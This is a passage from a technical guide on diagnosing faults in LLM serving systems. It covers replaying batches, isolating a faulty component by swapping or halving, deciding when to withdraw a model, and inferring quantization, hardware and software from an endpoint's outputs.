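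In Cankaya's experiments, the content of other requests in the batch never affected the result. But *Quantamination* (2026) describes small logit differences that arise across a batch under dynamic quantization, which sets the rounding scale while the model runs. An operator who uses dynamic quantization may have to replay the whole batch.

The replay can separate sampling errors from errors in the model's calculations. If the logits match those recorded on the server but the returned token is not the one that correct sampling would have chosen, the error is in the sampling software. Karvonen and colleagues also propose storing compressed fingerprints of the activations, which distinguished a 4-bit copy of the model from the original with an AUC above 0.999 after two output tokens. But the fingerprints cover only the calculations before sampling, so they would match even if the sampler chose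 the wrong token.

If possible, the operator should replay the request on another chip of the same type and on a different type of hardware. A defective chip produces errors that a healthy chip of the same type does not. A compiler fault like Anthropic's can recur on healthy chips of one type and vanish on others. Small differences between hardware types are normal, so the operator needs a tolerance for them. Karvonen and colleagues set theirs by pooling results from several acceptable configurations.

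Another kind of reference is Cankaya's program, which runs on an ordinary processor and reproduces the rounding of supported NVIDIA GPUs during inference. It matched the GPU's intermediate results bit for bit in the tested parts of Qwen3 4B, but it doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models.

When the logits differ, comparing intermediate results can show where the difference begins. *Ekka* (2026) automates this for serving engines such as vLLM. It matches the engine's components with those of a reference implementation, compares their activations on the same prompts and looks for a sudden jump in error. For example, if the errors after five successive components are 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 9.5 and 9.8 times their usual size, the fault is most likely in the fourth component. Ekka is meant to find faults in the model's code and kernels, not routing errors.

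### Swapping one component at a time

The operator can test a suspected cause by restoring only that component to its validated version. Cankaya's rough ranking of effects suggests which components to test first. Number format and quantization changed the outputs most, followed by the attention implementation and then the GPU model. Batch size, the division of the model among GPUs, and the choice between prefill and decode had smaller effects. A major update of NVIDIA's CUDA libraries, from version 11.8 to 12.1, changed intermediate results by 1 to 5 percent, so library versions are also worth testing early.

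When there are many possible causes, it is faster to restore half of them at once, then repeat the process with the half that contains the cause. OpenAI's team removed more than 60 feature flags, switches that turn pieces of software on or off. If exactly one of 60 flags caused a fault, repeated halving would find it in about six tests. Anthropic's engineers used a slower method on the Claude Code system prompt, removing individual lines and running a broader set of tests. One test showed that the instruction to write less lowered performance by 3 percent.

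Swapping can also point to the wrong component, because a swap that removes the symptom shows only that the component affects it. The fault may be elsewhere. At Anthropic, restoring the old sampling code would probably have made the missing tokens reappear, because that code contained the workaround. An engineer might then have blamed the new code and never found the fault in approximate top-k.

Each test needs enough requests to catch an intermittent fault and should cover several batch sizes. It should also use the production version of the software, since debugging tools can make a fault disappear.

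### When to withdraw the model

The table lists the most likely explanation for each result and the first response to it.

| Result | Likely cause | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Weight hashes differ from the record | Quantization, fine-tuning or a damaged file | Withdraw the changed copies and reload the validated weights |
| Hashes match, but all machines have changed | Software, settings or system prompt | Return to the last validated configuration |
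| All machines of one hardware type have changed | Compiler, kernel or driver for that type | Move traffic to other hardware |
| One machine still differs after a clean reinstallation | Defective hardware | Remove the machine from service |
| Machines pass, but the endpoint fails | Routing, caching or prompt construction | Reverse recent changes there and test the endpoint again |
| Replay gives the same logits but a different token | Sampling software or settings | Restore the validated sampler |
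| Replay reproduces the bad answer exactly | A weakness that validation missed, or a fault that the reference shares | Test on an independent reference and extend validation |

The operator should withdraw the whole model if errors could cause serious harm and the faulty part cannot be isolated quickly. If a validated version is available, the operator can restore it before fully explaining the fault. For example, Anthropic reversed the change on Sonnet 4 even though it never reproduced the compiler fault on that model. The operator should also rerun important requests from the affected period, because users may still be relying on wrong answers.

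Repeating the full validation adds little if the repaired system reproduces the baseline logits bit for bit in the validated configuration and its sampler and system prompt are unchanged. A repair that changes precision, kernels or sampling creates a new configuration, which needs at least the KL and flip tests used for a quantized copy. For example, Anthropic warned that its exact top-k operation could slightly change which tokens pass the top-p limit, and that some users might need to adjust top-p. New weights or a new system prompt require full validation.

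### What an outsider can infer

A customer without access to the servers can check how a shift is spread across responses. Suppose the average logprob has moved by 0.05. If nearly every response moved by about that amount, the provider has probably changed the weights, precision, software or prompt on every server. If 10 percent of responses moved by 0.5 and the rest didn't move, only some servers are likely to be affected. Bad responses that cluster in particular conversations suggest sticky routing. A shift that follows the time of day may come from changes in batch size.

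With an open model, the customer can also compare the endpoint with known quantized copies. Suppose the endpoint's average logprobs for three tokens have shifted by 0.05, −0.08 and 0.02 from the original. The customer runs two quantized copies and measures shifts of 0.06, −0.07 and 0.01 in the 4-bit copy and −0.01, 0.01 and 0.02 in the 8-bit copy. The cosine similarity with the endpoint's shifts is 0.98 for the 4-bit copy and −0.38 for the 8-bit copy, so the 4-bit copy is a much better match. A real comparison needs many tokens and prompts, because three shifts can easily match by chance. Even if the match is close, an untested quantization recipe or another kind of change might match equally well.

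If the exact weights are not public, copies of a closely related open model may be a rough substitute, since 8-bit quantization shifted related models in similar ways. But if the provider has fine-tuned its model, no public copy would show the combined effect of fine-tuning and quantization.

### Identifying hardware and software from outputs

Rounding differences can also help identify the hardware and software behind an endpoint. Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, asked models to generate random words and trained a classifier on the binary digits of the logits. With Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier distinguished 18 combinations of three GPUs, two number formats and three attention implementations with 83.9 percent accuracy, compared with 5.6 percent for guessing. It identified all nine BF16 combinations perfectly but averaged about 68 percent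 on the nine FP16 combinations.

The method worked much less well on models that the classifier had not seen in training. Its accuracy in distinguishing four number formats on such models ranged from 22.7 to 60.3 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Some systems also produced identical results. In tests with image classifiers, for instance, Zhang and colleagues could not distinguish two similar NVIDIA GPUs, the RTX 8000 and the RTX 2080 Ti. Changes in batch size also altered the logits, so an investigator would need reference data for each common size. The language-model experiments used the top 256 logits for each token, but commercial endpoints return at most 20 logprobs.

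*Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the text of the answers. It uses prompts for which small rounding differences can change the answer. Asked whether England had lost a game in the 1966 World Cup, Qwen2.5 7B gave "Yes" a probability of 0.38 on one system and 0.56 on another, so greedy decoding produced opposite answers. In other prompts, the model has to recall a string of rare characters, find a number in a long text or repeat a sentence 100 times. These tasks exercise different parts of the serving software.

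They tested 30 combinations of four engines, six attention implementations and three GPU types. The table gives average accuracy over three models, in percent.

| Component | Guessing | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine | 25 | 100 | 80 | 76 | 76 |
| Attention implementation | 17 | 100 | 71 | 58 | 46 |
| GPU type | 33 | 100 | 78 | 59 | 58 |

The perfect scores at a temperature of zero come from favourable conditions. The classifier was tested on the same systems it was trained on, and each prompt always had the same position in its batch, so it only had to match known patterns of answers. When Wimbauer and colleagues tested a batch size absent from the training data, accuracy in identifying the GPU type fell to between 68 and 97 percent, depending on the model. When the temperature differed from the training temperature, accuracy was below 50 percent for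 every component.

An outside investigator may not know the real settings. *Quantamination* points out that providers on platforms such as OpenRouter may apply their own sampling methods, so requesting a temperature of zero does not guarantee greedy decoding. The investigator also has to know the model and its system prompt, and build a reference system for every combination the provider might use. Wimbauer and colleagues consider this infeasible for proprietary systems from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A classifier like theirs also picks one of its reference systems even when the real system is not among them.
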